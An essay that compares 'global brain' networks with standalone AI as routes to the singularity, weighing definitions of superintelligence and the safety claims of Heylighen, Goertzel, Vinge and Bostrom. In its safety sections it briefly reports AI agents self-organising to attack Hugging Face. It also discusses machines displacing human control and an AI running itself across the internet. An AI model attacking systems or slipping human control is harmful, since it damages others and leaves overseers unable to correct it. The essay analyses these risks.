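According to the HuffPost summary of Heylighen's "Return to Eden?", "In 2014, we live in a world with global brain technology" and "we can actually see the singularity". The technologies it lists existed in 2014 and were good evidence that people were building a worldwide network with many uses. But a person can accept that all of them existed without expecting the benevolent system Heylighen predicts.

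Goertzel uses the term in two senses within a single paper. He first discusses a future network that early AGI would help to form, then concludes that "AGI is being thought-out by the Global Brain", meaning the people and institutions around the world who are working on AGI now. That community already exists, so it cannot be that future network. Perhaps he sees it as an earlier stage of the same thing, but its existence is still weak evidence that the later stage will come.

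Cadell Last, who wrote a thesis in Brussels on the global brain, is more careful on this point. P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* reproduces a passage in which he discusses two processes Heylighen had identified in globalisation: people and nations become more connected, and global institutions emerge to regulate what flows between them. Last thinks the first process is happening almost by itself, while the second "appears to be totally non-existent". That is an exaggeration, since bodies such as the World Trade Organization exist. But he is right to distinguish the two, because a doubling of internet traffic would be evidence for the first and not for the second.

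### Different milestones

Comparing the speed of different routes is fair only if they all have to reach the same standard, and that standard can easily shift. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires a system of many smaller intellects to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general fields. If present-day institutions count as cognitive systems, a collective superintelligence has to be far better than the best of them, whereas a single AI is usually called superintelligent if it greatly outperforms individual people.

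A large engineering firm might already pass the easier test in some fields, and so might civilisation as a whole. Weyl, in the talk the Harvard Gazette reported, counts civilisation as superintelligent now. Neither the firm nor civilisation as it stands would pass Bostrom's harder test. So, depending on the definition, a network can seem to have reached superintelligence long ago or to be far behind other routes.

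In *Global Brain* (2020), Last has another milestone in mind, which he calls in the subtitle a "distributed singularity". It would emerge from people and their information technology. He expects the network to become more intelligent and coherent than today's internet, and able to coordinate everything that civilisation needs to function. His book of the same year, *Global Brain Singularity*, describes a "future metasystem of human civilization" with a higher order of coherence.

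For Vinge, by contrast, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Either Last's singularity or Vinge's could therefore happen without the other. A well-run world federation of ordinary people might achieve most of the coordination Last hopes for without creating a superhuman mind, and a laboratory might create a superhuman AI while the nations around it were at war.

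A commentator can also change the milestone an author had in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel introduce Schneider's global brain as "a possible global interconnected superintelligence", though her definition also allows for savant systems. Someone who combined this description with her forecast of five to ten years might report that she expects superintelligence by 2035, when she has forecast something much easier to achieve.

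### Safety conclusions that do not carry over

Heylighen offered his benevolent network as a "much needed counterweight" to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots. But even if the network turned out as he hopes, it would not make a separate superintelligent robot safe unless it could stop that robot.

Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, because people would take part in it themselves. After reviewing his proposals, he was sure only that they might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so an entity built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. He thought that even an internet that woke up along with all mankind could be a nightmare. Bostrom similarly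 notes that greater collective intelligence need not leave a society better off or wiser.

Goertzel's comparison of Bostrom with two members of the Global Brain Institute, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, is harder to judge. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His well-known example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Weinbaum and Veitas start from what they call open-ended intelligence, a process in which varied agents become increasingly coordinated and form new groups that act as individuals, with no goal set in advance to direct them. They see this process in evolution, growing brains, slime moulds, beehives and human organisations. Weinbaum argues that abilities and goals shape each other as they develop, so one can't simply pair any abilities with any goals.

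Goertzel largely agrees with them. He observes that people's goals keep changing and explain only some of what people do. He also argues that future AGIs will not be a random sample of all possible minds, because people will build them, teach them and live with them. He complains that Bostrom treats the dangers of reward-maximising AI as if they were dangers of AI in general.

If the complaint is fair, Bostrom applied a warning about one kind of system to others. Goertzel comes close to doing the same with a reassurance. He concludes that once we see intelligence as open-ended, the dangers no longer "loom so large". A beehive may have no final goal, but we can infer little from that about an AI that a company has trained to pursue one. Goertzel describes his own project, OpenCog, as far more goal-driven than any human being, though he expects its goals only to guide it.

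The two pictures are compatible. A market as a whole has no goal, yet it contains firms that pursue profit relentlessly, and an open-ended network could contain an AI that pursues its goal just as relentlessly. An open-ended process can also be harmful. By his own ethical standards, Goertzel calls evolution by natural selection "extremely cruel and wasteful". The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had organised themselves much as Weinbaum and Veitas describe.

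The reassurance that "people will remain in charge" could also be true of a global brain in its first years and false later. Goertzel reports an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that in any system of humans and machines, either people must eventually hold the machines back to keep the two parts in balance, or the machines will do nearly everything, perhaps all but a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel replies that humans have not made ants obsolete. This offers some comfort about whether people would survive but none about whether they would keep control, since ants have no say in where we build roads.

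### Is a loose metaphor harmless?

Many terms in this debate are vague, including "intelligence". Goertzel credits Chalmers with showing that this vagueness need not matter. Even if intelligence is a mix of different abilities, the argument for a singularity can still work if technology can keep increasing some of the important ones. By that reasoning, the vagueness of "global brain" should not matter either.

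Chalmers, however, can specify that his argument needs only the ability to design intelligent systems, and set the other abilities aside. The senses of "global brain" have no such ability in common. An encyclopaedia doesn't design anything, a Web mind might design its own successor, and a planetary consciousness might only feel.

The phrase is harmless, and even helpful, when people use it to find one another, as the members of the Global Brain Group did. A charity can raise money for research into "cancer" without naming a type, but a doctor comparing two drugs has to say which cancer each one treats. Otherwise the worse drug could look better just because its patients had a milder disease.

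The routes are all happening at once and affecting one another, as Vinge noted in 2012. Better AI improves search engines, for example, and people's searches supply data for better AI. A subtler defence is that this makes any sharp division between the routes artificial. But to trace such an influence, we have to know which things are influencing which, and a name that covers both hides this.

### The comparison without the phrase

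To answer the question "Is the global brain a faster and safer route to the singularity than AI?", one must first choose a milestone, such as designing AI systems better than the best human teams can, and then replace "the global brain" with answers to the five questions. The replacement could be, for example, a worldwide network of people and software that nobody controls, an AI that runs itself across the internet, or one company's AI with millions of users as nodes.

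| | Network of people and software | AI that runs itself | Company's AI with users as nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would count as progress? | People and machines together design better AI than either can alone | The AI improves its own design without instructions | The company's AI designs better successors |
| Who could stop it? | No single organisation | Perhaps nobody | The company, while it keeps control |
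| What is the main danger? | Harmful decisions that nobody intended, as in a bank run | Goals that people do not share | Misuse by the owner, or loss of control |

The original question has now become three. In the second column it is nearly meaningless, because it amounts to whether an AI would be faster than AI. In the third, the question is whether having users as nodes helps the company's AI to design a successor. The company could investigate that by training one version of the AI with user data and another without it. Anthropic's report that Claude leads part of its AI research is relevant to the third column, but it is not evidence that an AI could run itself across the internet.

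Only the first column still sets people working with machines against machines working alone. Even there, speed and safety have to be judged separately. A network that nobody controls might design better AI sooner because thousands of groups can try different ideas at once. For the same reason, it might be unable to stop if one of those ideas turned out to be dangerous.

Whether a global brain is conscious does not affect these comparisons, though it would matter a great deal if somebody proposed to switch the system off.
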